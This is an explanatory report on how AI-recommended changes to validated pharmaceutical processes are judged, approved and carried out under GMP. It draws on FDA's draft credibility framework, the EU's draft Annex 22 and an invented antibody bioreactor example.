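# AI-Recommended Process Changes in Regulated Laboratories and Manufacturing: Evidence, Approval and Authority to Execute

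## Validated processes and the three decisions behind every change

Manufacturers of medicines and medical devices, and the laboratories that test their products, follow written processes that they have validated before use. For many products, a regulator has also approved a description of the process. Processes still change because suppliers close, equipment wears out, and people who run a process for years learn things that its designers did not know. Engineers, analysts and operators have always proposed these changes, and AI systems now do too. For example, a model trained on production records may recommend a new temperature, and a language model may draft a new test procedure.

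Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality, governs how a company handles a recommended change. The company must decide whether the evidence for the change is good enough, whether its quality system and the regulator allow it, and who or what may carry it out. In everyday speech, "approved" can refer to any of these decisions, so they are easy to confuse.

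### What a validated process is

A validated process is one for which the manufacturer has documented evidence that it consistently gives acceptable results under defined conditions. *Process Validation* (2011), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes validation as work that continues for the life of the product, with the company collecting and evaluating data from process design onwards to show that the process can keep delivering good product. The European Union's definition, quoted in an FDA slide presentation, ties the evidence to a process "operated within established parameters". This condition matters for any proposed change because evidence gathered at one temperature, for example, does not automatically apply at another.

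FDA divides process validation into three stages. During process design, developers run laboratory and pilot experiments to learn how materials and settings affect the result, then use the findings to set operating ranges. During process qualification, the company checks its building and equipment and then makes full-scale batches under a written protocol, usually with more sampling and testing than in routine production. It must complete this stage before it sells the product. During continued process verification, which lasts as long as the company makes the product, staff collect data to confirm that the process remains under control. FDA expects this monitoring to reveal opportunities for improvement as well as problems, and it refers companies to the methods of the first two stages for evaluating them. An AI system that searches production data for a better setting is therefore doing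 a job that FDA's 2011 guidance already assigned to people.

The industry once relied more on testing the finished product. According to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012), a series of contaminations in large bottles of injectable fluid during the 1970s pushed regulators and manufacturers towards understanding the process itself. One problem with relying on product testing is that opened vials cannot be sold, so a laboratory tests only a sample. If one vial in 100 is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the laboratory would usually pass the batch.

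A larger sample helps with that problem but not with others. FDA notes that some properties, such as whether a purification step has cleared viruses, are hard to measure in the product, and that some products are too complex for analysts to characterise fully. Tests also detect only what they were designed to detect, and a changed process may produce an impurity for which nobody has set a limit.

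US rules for finished medicines, set out in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), still require manufacturers to confirm by laboratory testing that each batch meets its specifications before release. As FDA notes, US law also treats a drug as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice, so a batch can meet every specification and still be illegal to sell.

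### An invented antibody process

The following example and its numbers are invented, and later sections develop it further. A company holds approval for an antibody medicine. Living cells make the antibody in a bioreactor, a tank with controlled temperature and nutrients. The approved process lowers the bioreactor's temperature to 33.0 °C. The marketing approval states a range of 32.5 to 33.5 °C, called the registered range. The controller holds the temperature within 0.3 °C of its setpoint, so the tank stays between 32.7 and 33.3 °C. Mean yield is 5.0 grams of antibody per litre.

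An AI system offers two proposals:

- **Proposal A** moves the setpoint to 32.7 °C.
- **Proposal B** moves it to 31.5 °C, with a predicted yield of 5.4 g/L, or 8% more antibody from the same tank.

Proposal A looks like a small adjustment within the registered range, but a controller that can stray by 0.3 °C could cool the tank to 32.4 °C, just below the lower limit. Proposal B would set the temperature 1 °C below that limit.

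Temperature here is a critical process parameter, a setting the company must control because varying it affects critical quality attributes. These are the properties that must stay within limits for the product to be safe and effective. For an antibody, they typically include the share of molecules that have clumped together and the pattern of sugar chains attached to them. QbDWorks' *QbD Definitions* gives the industry's wording for both terms. A prediction of 5.4 g/L concerns only how much antibody the cells make, so the company could reach that yield and still have to throw the antibody away because its quality attributes are outside their limits.

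FDA prefers to treat criticality as a continuum rather than classify each parameter as either critical or non-critical. It expects tighter control where the risk is higher, and expects companies to reassess each parameter as they learn more. Lowering the temperature from 33 °C to 31.5 °C, for example, may make a setting important that barely mattered before.

A proposal must pass through change control and the quality unit before it is applied to the tank. Change control is the documented procedure through which a company proposes, assesses, approves, carries out and checks a change. The quality unit is the group, independent of production, with authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. In US rules, eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* extends that authority to every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.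 The unit's independence matters most when a change is expected to increase output, as proposal B is, because the production department then has its own reason to want the change.

The bioreactor in the example makes a drug's active ingredient, while the detailed US rules cited here cover finished products. FDA still enforces validation for active ingredients directly under the statute, and it refers manufacturers to ICH Q7 for the details. ICH Q7 is a guideline from the international body through which regulators and industry agree on common technical standards.

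### Three separate decisions

| Decision | Who decides | On what record | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Subject matter experts; the quality unit approves the study plan and report | Study protocol, data and signed report | Whether the company and the regulator allow the change |
| Do the company and, where required, the regulator permit the change? | The quality unit, and the regulator for changes that need its consent | Change-control record; the regulator's approval or the company's notice to it | When the change starts, on which equipment and by whose hand |
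| Who may execute it? | Production and quality managers, who assign the task to qualified people or a validated control system | Master production record in force, training records, system access rights | Whether the resulting batch is fit to sell |

The evidence decision is a scientific judgement about one particular change. It belongs to subject matter experts with demonstrated knowledge of the process or test method, and it usually requires more than one kind of expertise. FDA recommends a team that spans process engineering, analytical chemistry, microbiology, statistics, manufacturing and quality assurance. For qualification batches, it also wants written success criteria, approved by the quality unit, before anyone runs the first batch, so that the team cannot choose a standard to fit the results. If the experts find the evidence for proposal B convincing, their conclusion is about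 how cells behave at 31.5 °C and does not change the marketing approval, which specifies 32.5 to 33.5 °C.

A change may need permission from both the company and the regulator. The rules in the eCFR require the departments concerned and the quality unit to review and approve any change to a written production procedure. Established conditions are the parts of an approval file that a company cannot change without involving the regulator. Some changes to them need the regulator's approval before the company acts, and others require only a notice. A company that sells in many countries may need separate approval in each.

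Authority to execute is the right, held by a named person or a validated control system, to put an approved change into operation. Much of this authority depends on the master production record, the template from which staff prepare the record for each batch. Under the eCFR rules, one person prepares and signs this template and a second person checks and signs it. The rules also allow only authorized personnel to change it on a computer, and require everyone who works on a batch to have the education, training or experience for the task. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software architecture with a similar division. People review, correct or override a model's output in one layer, and a separate layer puts approved decisions into effect, by hand or through automated controls,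 and logs each action.

In ordinary practice, the three decisions can have different answers, as when a company has an improvement that works but may not yet use it. *Industry One-Voice-of-Quality (1VQ) Solutions* (Ramnarine, Vinther and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single change usually takes years to win approval worldwide, even when it lowers the risk to patients. It also describes a dilemma for quality managers, whose company may need a change to stay compliant with GMP in one country while another country has not yet approved it. Quality chiefs at more than 20 drug companies endorsed the paper, and they were arguing for the freedom to make more changes without prior approval, so "usually" is the industry's own account of its burden. It is not disputed, however, that a company with strong evidence for a change still has to ask the same authorities for approval.

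Even after a change is approved, operators must follow the existing procedure until the revised one takes effect. Suppose the quality unit and the regulator have both accepted a new setpoint, and the revised master record takes effect on Monday. An operator who enters the new value on the Friday before has departed from the procedure in force. The company must record and justify that deviation, even though everyone agrees the new value is better.

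A setting can also remain approved after the evidence for it no longer applies. Suppose a company validates a setting, obtains every approval and trains its operators, and a year later a supplier alters an ingredient in the nutrient mix. The setting is still approved and the operators are still authorized to use it, but the supporting studies used the original ingredient. Although nobody has broken a rule, the company needs to revisit the first decision, whether the evidence supports the setting.

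### What an AI recommendation adds

None of the three decisions depends on who or what proposed the change. A poor proposal should fail at the same point and for the same reasons whether it comes from an engineer or a model. The source does, however, affect the workload of the people who decide.

AI can propose more process changes, and much faster. Romero-Obon and colleagues describe models that take in continuous data from sensors, production software and laboratory systems, whereas older monitoring relied on periodic samples and reviews of past results. They cite industry and press reports for a rough estimate that 35% of companies are piloting or using AI in this kind of monitoring. A model that reruns after each batch can produce a new recommendation each time, but the study needed to confirm one recommendation may take weeks, and the approvals may take years. Making more changes also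 makes their effects harder to separate. If a company changes temperature and feeding schedule in the same month, it will not be able to tell from the next few batches which change had which effect.

The reasons for an AI-recommended change may be hard to inspect. An engineer who proposes 31.5 °C can explain that colder cells divide more slowly and put more of their resources into making antibody, and a colleague can design an experiment to test this. A model trained on past batches may output only the setpoint and the predicted yield. A language model will readily generate an explanation, but the explanation need not reflect how the model arrived at the number.

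The source of the proposal cannot hold responsibility either. The US rules in the eCFR require a company to use consultants with suitable education, training or experience, and to record their names, addresses and qualifications. An AI system that gives the same advice does not fit these requirements. It fits better under the rules for automated equipment, which a company may use if it works satisfactorily and staff check it routinely under a written program. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*, reported a similar view from Tina Kiang, who directs the division of FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality that deals with regulations and guidance. At a conference, Kiang told manufacturers to think of AI as software that provides an output, and said that the quality unit controls how they use that output.

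FDA applied the principle in April 2026, in a warning letter to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). Inspectors found that it had sold its products without validating the process. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. In the terms used here, the firm had gone ahead without evidence that its process worked or an effective quality review to permit it. FDA told the firm that if it resumed production, an authorized human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation.

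NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The letter is weak evidence of how AI performs in a well-run plant, because FDA also found insects and filth in the building and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It is much better evidence of where FDA places responsibility, since the agency based its demand on the existing statute and the ordinary rules about the quality unit and written procedures, with no special rule for AI. FDA said human review should ensure that AI-generated documents are accurate and compliant, but it did not prescribe a method. A company whose AI system produces recommendations faster than its experts can study them will have to work one out.

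## How AI systems arrive at a recommendation, and which may be used

The checks an expert needs to make on a recommendation depend on how the AI system arrived at it. The recommendation may come from a statistical model fitted to batch records or from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. It may also come from a language-model agent that reads records and literature and drafts the change. The method also affects whether a company may use the system. European regulators have drafted rules that would allow only some kinds of model in critical work, and they are now reconsidering which kinds to allow.

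### Statistical models fitted to batch records

A company that has made a product for years holds a record of every batch. To build a model, data scientists arrange these records in a table with one row per batch. Most columns hold settings and measurements, such as temperature, feed volumes and oxygen levels, and one holds a result, such as yield. The data scientists fit an equation that predicts the result from the other columns, then check it on batches left out of the fitting. One common method, partial least squares regression, condenses measurements that rise and fall together into a few combined variables. To produce a recommendation, software tries many combinations of settings in the fitted equation and reports the one with the best predicted result.

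Le, Kabbur and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate analysis of cell culture bioprocess data*, analysed 243 production runs from Genentech's plant in Vacaville, California, with 134 process parameters for each. They could accurately predict the final antibody concentration using data from the early stages of the production culture. They also found that the cells' consumption of lactate, a by-product of their metabolism, was a useful sign of how a run would end.

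The study predicted outcomes without changing the process, and a model can predict outcomes well but still be unreliable for choosing process changes. For example, healthy cells may both consume more lactate and make more antibody. Lactate would then predict yield very well, but an engineer who lowered lactate by some other means might not increase yield.

Routine production also gives a model little to learn from, because a validated process is meant to stay the same. The antibody tank, for example, has stayed between 32.7 and 33.3 °C. Proposal B's predicted gain of 0.4 g/L over 1.5 °C is about 0.27 g/L per degree. At that rate, the coldest and warmest conditions in the records would differ by only about 0.16 g/L, which ordinary variation between batches could easily hide. A prediction for 31.5 °C would also extrapolate to 1.2 °C below the lowest temperature in the records.

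### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation deals with missing data by choosing which experiment to run next. It is most useful for slow or expensive experiments, such as a two-week cell culture.

The laboratory first runs a few experiments, and software fits a model to the results, usually a Gaussian process. The model predicts a bell-shaped distribution of likely yields for every untested setting. The mean of that distribution, μ, is the predicted yield, and its standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

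The software then scores each candidate setting. A widely used score is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a new result would beat the best result so far, *b*, if any result below *b* counts as zero gain:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. A setting can score well because its predicted yield is high or because that prediction is still uncertain.

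Suppose the antibody company's development scientists have run small bioreactors at several temperatures, and the best run yielded 5.2 g/L. For 31.8 °C, the model predicts a mean of 5.3 g/L with an uncertainty of 0.2. Then z is (5.3 − 5.2) / 0.2 = 0.5, Φ(0.5) is about 0.691 and φ(0.5) is about 0.352. The expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.691 + 0.2 × 0.352, or about 0.14 g/L. The software makes the same calculation for the other candidates:

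| Candidate | Predicted mean (g/L) | Uncertainty (g/L) | Expected improvement (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.0 °C | 5.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 31.8 °C | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 30.5 °C | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The software picks 30.5 °C, even though the model predicts a lower yield there than in the best run so far. The model's predictions for very cold cultures are so uncertain that a large gain is still possible. If the laboratory tries 30.5 °C and gets only 4.7 g/L, the software refits the model, its predictions for very cold settings fall, and the next pick is likely to be near 31.8 °C. After several rounds, the highest predicted mean might be 5.4 g/L at 31.5 °C, which is proposal B.

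A high expected improvement means only that an experiment is worth running, so a reviewer needs to know whether the system is suggesting an experiment or recommending a setting for production.

The basic formula also includes only yield. Engineers can include quality attributes by modelling each one and multiplying the expected improvement by the probability that the attributes stay within their limits. If 31.8 °C had a 60% chance of keeping clumped antibody below its limit, the temperature's score would fall from 0.14 to about 0.08, assuming the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. Any attribute they leave out has no effect on the score. The formula also treats the best result as exact, although a repeat of the 5.2 g/L run might yield 5.0.

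### Language-model agents

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting each using probabilities learned from a large body of text. An agent is a language model that can repeatedly use tools, such as a database search or a program that runs code, until it finishes a task. An agent asked to raise the antibody yield might search the batch records, retrieve published studies of cooler cultures, run a regression, and draft a change request with a rationale. It could also call a Bayesian optimiser, so one recommendation may combine several methods.

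The industry often describes more modest uses for generative AI, which produces new text or other content. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug-makers' associations, lists drafting content for regulatory reports, analysing trends, making quality reports easier to read, and searching a company's accumulated knowledge.

Some of these tasks demand more of the model than others. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) contrasts finding and summarising closed deviation reports that may be related to a new one with determining the probable root cause from the same reports. An agent's success at the first task does not establish that it can do the second. Similarly, for proposal B, an accurate summary of ten papers on cool cultures does not establish that the agent can predict how this company's cells will behave.

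An agent's draft mixes statements that need different checks. A reviewer can repeat the database query behind a number and open the paper behind a citation. The model composes the argument connecting them itself, so an expert has to judge whether it is sound. Because the model samples its words, the same request may produce 31.5 °C one time and 32 °C the next.

### Published cases of AI-proposed changes

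*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda et al., 2022) describes using Bayesian optimisation to direct a laboratory robot that turned stem cells into retinal pigment cells, a candidate treatment for eye disease. The system tested 143 of about 200 million possible combinations of settings in 111 days. The best culture scored 88% higher on pigmentation, the researchers' measure of success, than cultures made with the earlier procedure.

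In December 2025, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, reported using the language model GPT-5 to revise a protocol for cloning, which here means joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria that copy them. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out and returned the results, and the model proposed more. After several rounds, the same amount of DNA gave 79 times as many correct clones. The changes included adding two proteins that help matching DNA strands pair, and handling the bacteria differently before they took up the DNA.

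In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated biology laboratories, described a system in which people did less of the work. It worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, software checked that the laboratory's equipment could run them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. It made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best earlier result of $698.

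These results show that AI systems can find improvements to laboratory protocols, including ones that experienced scientists had not tried. But all three projects took place outside GMP, and none produced a medicine for sale. The researchers could test many poor conditions to find a good one, which a company cannot do with batches meant for patients. They also measured success by pigmentation, the number of correct clones and cost per gram, none of which covers the full set of quality attributes an antibody must have.

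The projects do not establish whether such improvements would carry over to a production tank, remain consistent over many batches, and pass change control and regulatory review. They suggest that these methods fit best in the development laboratory, where a company can let an optimiser or an agent explore freely before bringing one well-studied proposal into the GMP system.

### What the EU's draft Annex 22 covers

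Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide covers computerised systems, and a draft Annex 22 would add rules for AI. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. According to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), the draft is intended for both organisations' GMP guides and was open for public comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Companies outside the EU also have reason to follow it because, as Drapeau notes, manufacturers that export to the EU must meet EU GMP.

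The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, runs to six pages. It applies to models that people have trained on data, rather than programmed explicitly, and that a company uses in critical GMP applications. These are uses with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Within them, a model must meet two conditions:

- **It must be static.** Its parameters stay fixed during use. Models that continuously and automatically learn from new data "should not be used in critical GMP applications".
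- **It must be deterministic.** Identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft uses the same words to exclude models whose output might vary.

The draft concludes from these conditions that generative AI and large language models also should not be used in critical applications. A company may use them in non-critical applications if qualified and trained people take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit their purpose.

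A regression that data scientists fit to batch records and then freeze meets both conditions, so the company could use it for critical work if it also satisfied the draft's testing rules. Bayesian optimisation is harder to classify. The draft calls an output probabilistic when it may differ for the same input. A Gaussian process with fixed data gives the same mean and uncertainty every time, so reporting an uncertainty does not make it probabilistic in the draft's sense. However, an optimiser that refits itself after every batch is learning during use, which the draft rules out. A company could argue that an optimiser is static if people approve each refit as a new version, but it would have to decide each time whether to test the model again.

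The draft excludes language models as a class, with no exception for those that engineers make more repeatable by having them always choose the most probable token. It does not mention agents. Drapeau reasons that an agent's status depends on its properties, so an agent built on a language model counts as generative. If such an agent chooses the inputs for a frozen regression, runs it and reports the output, the regression may be acceptable even though the agent is not.

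The draft covers systems used to manufacture medicines and their active substances. An optimiser that picks temperatures for small research bioreactors is not used to manufacture either, so on a natural reading the exclusion does not stop a company from using one to find proposal B.

### A language model that only advises

Suppose a language model recommends a value for a critical process parameter, and a qualified engineer decides whether to use it. The company might argue that only the engineer's decision directly affects the product.

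PIC/S's draft annex is written for critical applications, yet it includes provisions for models that only supply input to a human decision. A use can therefore be critical even when a person decides. The sentence that permits language models with a human in the loop applies only to non-critical applications, so adding a reviewer does not make a critical use acceptable.

The answer then depends on what counts as "direct impact", and the draft does not define it. Three uses of a language model in the antibody process show how much turns on this:

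- **Advice during a batch.** An operator asks the model what temperature to set and enters the answer. Only the operator's judgement stands between the model's output and the product, so it is hard to call the impact indirect.
- **An idea for a study.** Months before any change, the model suggests that 31.5 °C may be worth investigating. The company runs experiments, and the quality unit judges the change on their results. A bad suggestion costs the company laboratory time, and it has a strong case that this use is non-critical.
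- **A summary for approval.** The model condenses the study's results for the quality unit. If it leaves out a failed test and nobody compares the summary with the data, the unit may approve a harmful change. This use affects data integrity, so the company should treat it as critical unless reviewers work from the original records.

In each case the company should ask whether anything besides a person's impression of the advice would reveal a mistake. An experiment would, but a reviewer may miss a mistake in a plausible answer. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to propose a risk rating for each deviation, and its quality team approved the ratings one by one. At a packaging site, the tool rated every deviation medium or low, including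 some that should have been rated high. It had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile" that packaging staff seldom used. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of ratings across sites.

This account comes from one consultant, who gives no figures and does not identify the type of model. It still shows that qualified people can approve a series of wrong recommendations when each one looks reasonable, so a company cannot assume that a model's recommendation is harmless because a qualified person approved it.

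### The argument over the exclusion

The case for excluding language models rests on more than their variable output. As Drapeau points out, the industry already controls variable things, including cell-based tests and people. The difficulty is that several of the usual ways of gaining confidence in a model fail together:

- A company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it cannot show that its test questions were new to the model.
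- The model's explanations of its answers may not reflect how it reached them.
- The probability a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so it can be wrong without any warning sign.
- A vendor that hosts the model may change it without the company noticing, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

This is a strong argument against relying on today's language models for critical decisions, but it supports a narrower rule than the draft's. The draft also excludes from critical work a Gaussian process that keeps learning from a company's own experiments, even though its training data are known and the company can check its stated uncertainties against later results. A company that runs its own frozen copy of a language model removes the risk of unannounced changes, although the other three problems remain.

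Industry groups object to how the draft sorts models. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications where a company can justify them through science and risk management. It argued that restricting critical work to static models would hold back innovation. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because the ICH Q9(R1) international guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree. Related ICH guidance already sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality.

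ISPE's most persuasive point is that "critical" and "direct impact" are not clearly defined. It warned that companies may therefore read the terms too cautiously and avoid useful systems. A company could also read them too generously and claim that advice given during a batch has only an indirect impact. Either way, inspectors and manufacturers could reach opposite conclusions about the same use.

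ISPE also argued that suitable measures exist for generative models. Its examples include the Brier score, which compares a system's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, and measures of relevance and coherence. These could help a company compare systems, but they do not show whether the test material was in the model's training data, and a coherent recommendation can still include the wrong temperature.

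### EMA's reconsideration and the current status

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) in its notes of a meeting with industry associations on 4 February 2026. There, the associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications within a robust risk-based framework. The regulators said they were there to listen and took no position.

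By May, a change of approach was under open discussion. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group would decide whether the annex should stop distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models. The alternative was to focus on how a model affects product quality and patient safety, and how the company can reduce the risks.

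EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts to present evidence and a closed day for the drafting group to review it. Much of the discussion was to be about guardrails, the controls around a model that prevent, catch or contain bad outputs. On the page announcing the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can deal with invented data and incorrect recommendations, and what evidence would prove they work. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

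These questions suggest that EMA is willing to loosen the exclusion but has not decided to. The presentations came largely from one side of the argument. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations, including ISPE. The drafting group will need to account for this imbalance when it weighs the input.

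Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026. Bhandari described it as a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had announced no adoption by 12 November, although its news page listed other revisions to its GMP guide. The exclusion of generative AI is therefore still a proposal that inspectors cannot yet enforce.

EMA's documents give different dates for the final version. In February, EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for sending the final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, puts publication in early 2027. The work plan and the minutes are compatible if the Commission takes some weeks to publish the text. Early 2027 is the better date to plan for, since it is the most recent estimate and no final text had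 appeared by mid-November.

The rules may not take effect as soon as they are published. The Commission published a revised annex on product samples on 23 June 2026, and it took effect three months later. A similar interval would bring Annex 22 into force in the spring or summer of 2027, though EMA has not announced a date.

### The US approach

FDA has not excluded any class of model. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI used to support regulatory decisions about drugs, including decisions about manufacturing. The guidance starts from the model's context of use, meaning the specific question the model helps to answer and the role its output plays in the decision. Drapeau describes seven steps by which the company then assesses whether the model is credible enough for that context, with the effort depending on the risk. ISPE cited FDA's graduated treatment of risk when it asked EMA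 to change its approach.

Under the US approach, using a language model to suggest a temperature for study and using one to advise an operator during a batch are different contexts of use, even if the software is identical. The company would need far more evidence for advice during a batch, because a mistake could reach the product quickly. It might never be able to supply that evidence, for the same reasons that support the European exclusion, but the US approach allows it to try.

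The two agencies are working to bring their approaches closer. They jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026, and EMA expected a shared glossary of about 50 terms by the end of the year. The glossary will not settle whether a language model may advise on a critical parameter. Until EMA decides that, a company that makes the antibody for both markets takes the least risk if it uses language models to find and draft proposals, and uses static, deterministic models, which it can test, for critical advice during production.

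## Judging the evidence for a recommended change

Before the antibody company acts on proposal B, its subject matter experts must judge whether the model is credible for the way the company uses it, and whether the evidence supports this particular change.

Testing a model helps a company decide which recommendations deserve an expensive study, but it cannot replace testing the recommended change. A regression might predict the yields of past batches accurately and still be wrong about 31.5 °C, a temperature at which the plant has never run a batch. An untested chatbot might suggest the same temperature, and a careful experiment might then show that the change works.

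### FDA's seven steps for judging a model

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the draft guidance of January 2025, gives a method for judging a model. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for one context of use, which the company earns by collecting evidence. A company therefore cannot establish that a model is credible in general. For proposal B, the steps would be:

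1. Define the question. The company might ask, "Does lowering the culture temperature from 33.0 to 31.5 °C raise yield and keep every quality attribute within its limits?"
2. Define the context of use. The company describes what it will model, how it will use the output, and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.
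4. Plan how to establish credibility. The plan describes the model, its data and training, and how the company will test it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk has two parts, which the company rates separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong answer could cause, considering its severity and probability. The company rates the consequence without considering how it uses the model.

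FDA illustrates the ratings with software that uses images to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low, and FDA rates the overall risk as medium. In a second example, a model's output alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction. FDA rates the model's influence, the decision consequence and the overall risk as high.

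If the answer about proposal B is wrong, patients could receive antibody with altered quality attributes, so the decision consequence is high. If the company changed the temperature because of the prediction alone, the model's influence would also be high. If it used the prediction only to choose what to study, and its experts judged the change on experimental results, the influence would be low. The risk would then be medium, by analogy with the vials. The experiments would give the company a way to catch the model's mistake, but a mistake that got through would be just as harmful.

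The risk rating determines how much work the fourth step requires. FDA may ask for minimal information about a low-risk model, and for everything on its list or more about a high-risk one. The company must show that its data are accurate, complete, traceable and sufficient to represent the manufacturing process. It must test the model on independent data, such as different batches, and report performance with confidence intervals. If a person will act on the output, the company should evaluate the person and the model together.

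The company must also explain how well its test data match the conditions in which it will use the model. FDA warns that a model developed on historical data may perform worse when new data differ from them. This warning would apply to a model of the antibody process that was developed and tested on batches at 32.7 to 33.3 °C but used at 31.5 °C.

FDA lists several options for a model that falls short at the seventh step. The company can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, or add controls that reduce the risk. It can also change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the context of use. For a process change, adding other evidence is often the simplest option, because the company needs experiments anyway.

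The output of a model that passes all seven steps still needs human review. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of whether this review may become lighter as a model proves more reliable, which FDA's April warning letter does not settle.

### Which manufacturing uses the FDA draft covers

The draft covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA defines regulatory decision-making to include actions that companies take to comply with good manufacturing practice, so a company could be within the scope even if it never submits the model's output to the agency. FDA says the company may keep the report on the model's credibility on file for inspectors, but should discuss with the agency whether to submit it.

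FDA's list of example uses includes "facilitating the selection of manufacturing conditions", which closely describes proposal B. FDA works through only one manufacturing use in detail, the vial inspection system, and stops at the third step. The draft also discusses how manufacturers should maintain a model after they start using it.

The guidance does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI that makes operations more efficient, for example by allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, provided the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An agent that only copies approved results into a change-request form would probably fall outside the guidance, but one that summarises them for the quality unit might not. For medical devices, FDA refers companies to its device guidances.

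FDA has not finalised the draft. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists drug guidances issued between 12 January and 20 October 2026, contains no final version, and its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the document as a draft in mid-2026. As a draft, it is not binding, and even a final version would let companies use another approach that satisfies the law.

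It is still a reasonable working guide. FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components and on over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper. In the January 2026 talk that Eglovitch reported, FDA's Tina Kiang told manufacturers to use model influence and decision consequence to decide how much testing an AI model needs before they build it into a process.

FDA may issue more specific guidance. *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026* includes a document on quality considerations for AI and machine learning in drug manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in July that FDA's drug centre had added another on software assurance for AI-based manufacturing systems. The plans do not bind the agency, and neither document had appeared on the agency's list by 20 October. *The FDA was all in on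 AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had raised questions about the future of its AI work, although the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority.

### How draft Annex 22 would test a model

The EU's draft Annex 22, which covers only static, deterministic models in critical uses, is more prescriptive about testing than FDA's draft. PIC/S would make a subject matter expert responsible for describing the intended use, including common and rare variations in the model's inputs, and for setting the acceptance criteria, the pass marks the model must reach. The company must approve both before testing begins, and must investigate and justify any failure or any test data it leaves out.

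The right measure of performance depends on the task. For a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject", one measure is sensitivity, which could be the share of defective units it catches. For a model that predicts yield, the company could use the typical size of its errors, compared with a baseline. If yield averages 5.0 g/L and varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.25 g/L, a model that predicted 5.0 g/L for every batch would have a typical error of 0.25 g/L. Another model with the same error would have given no evidence that it had learned anything about temperature.

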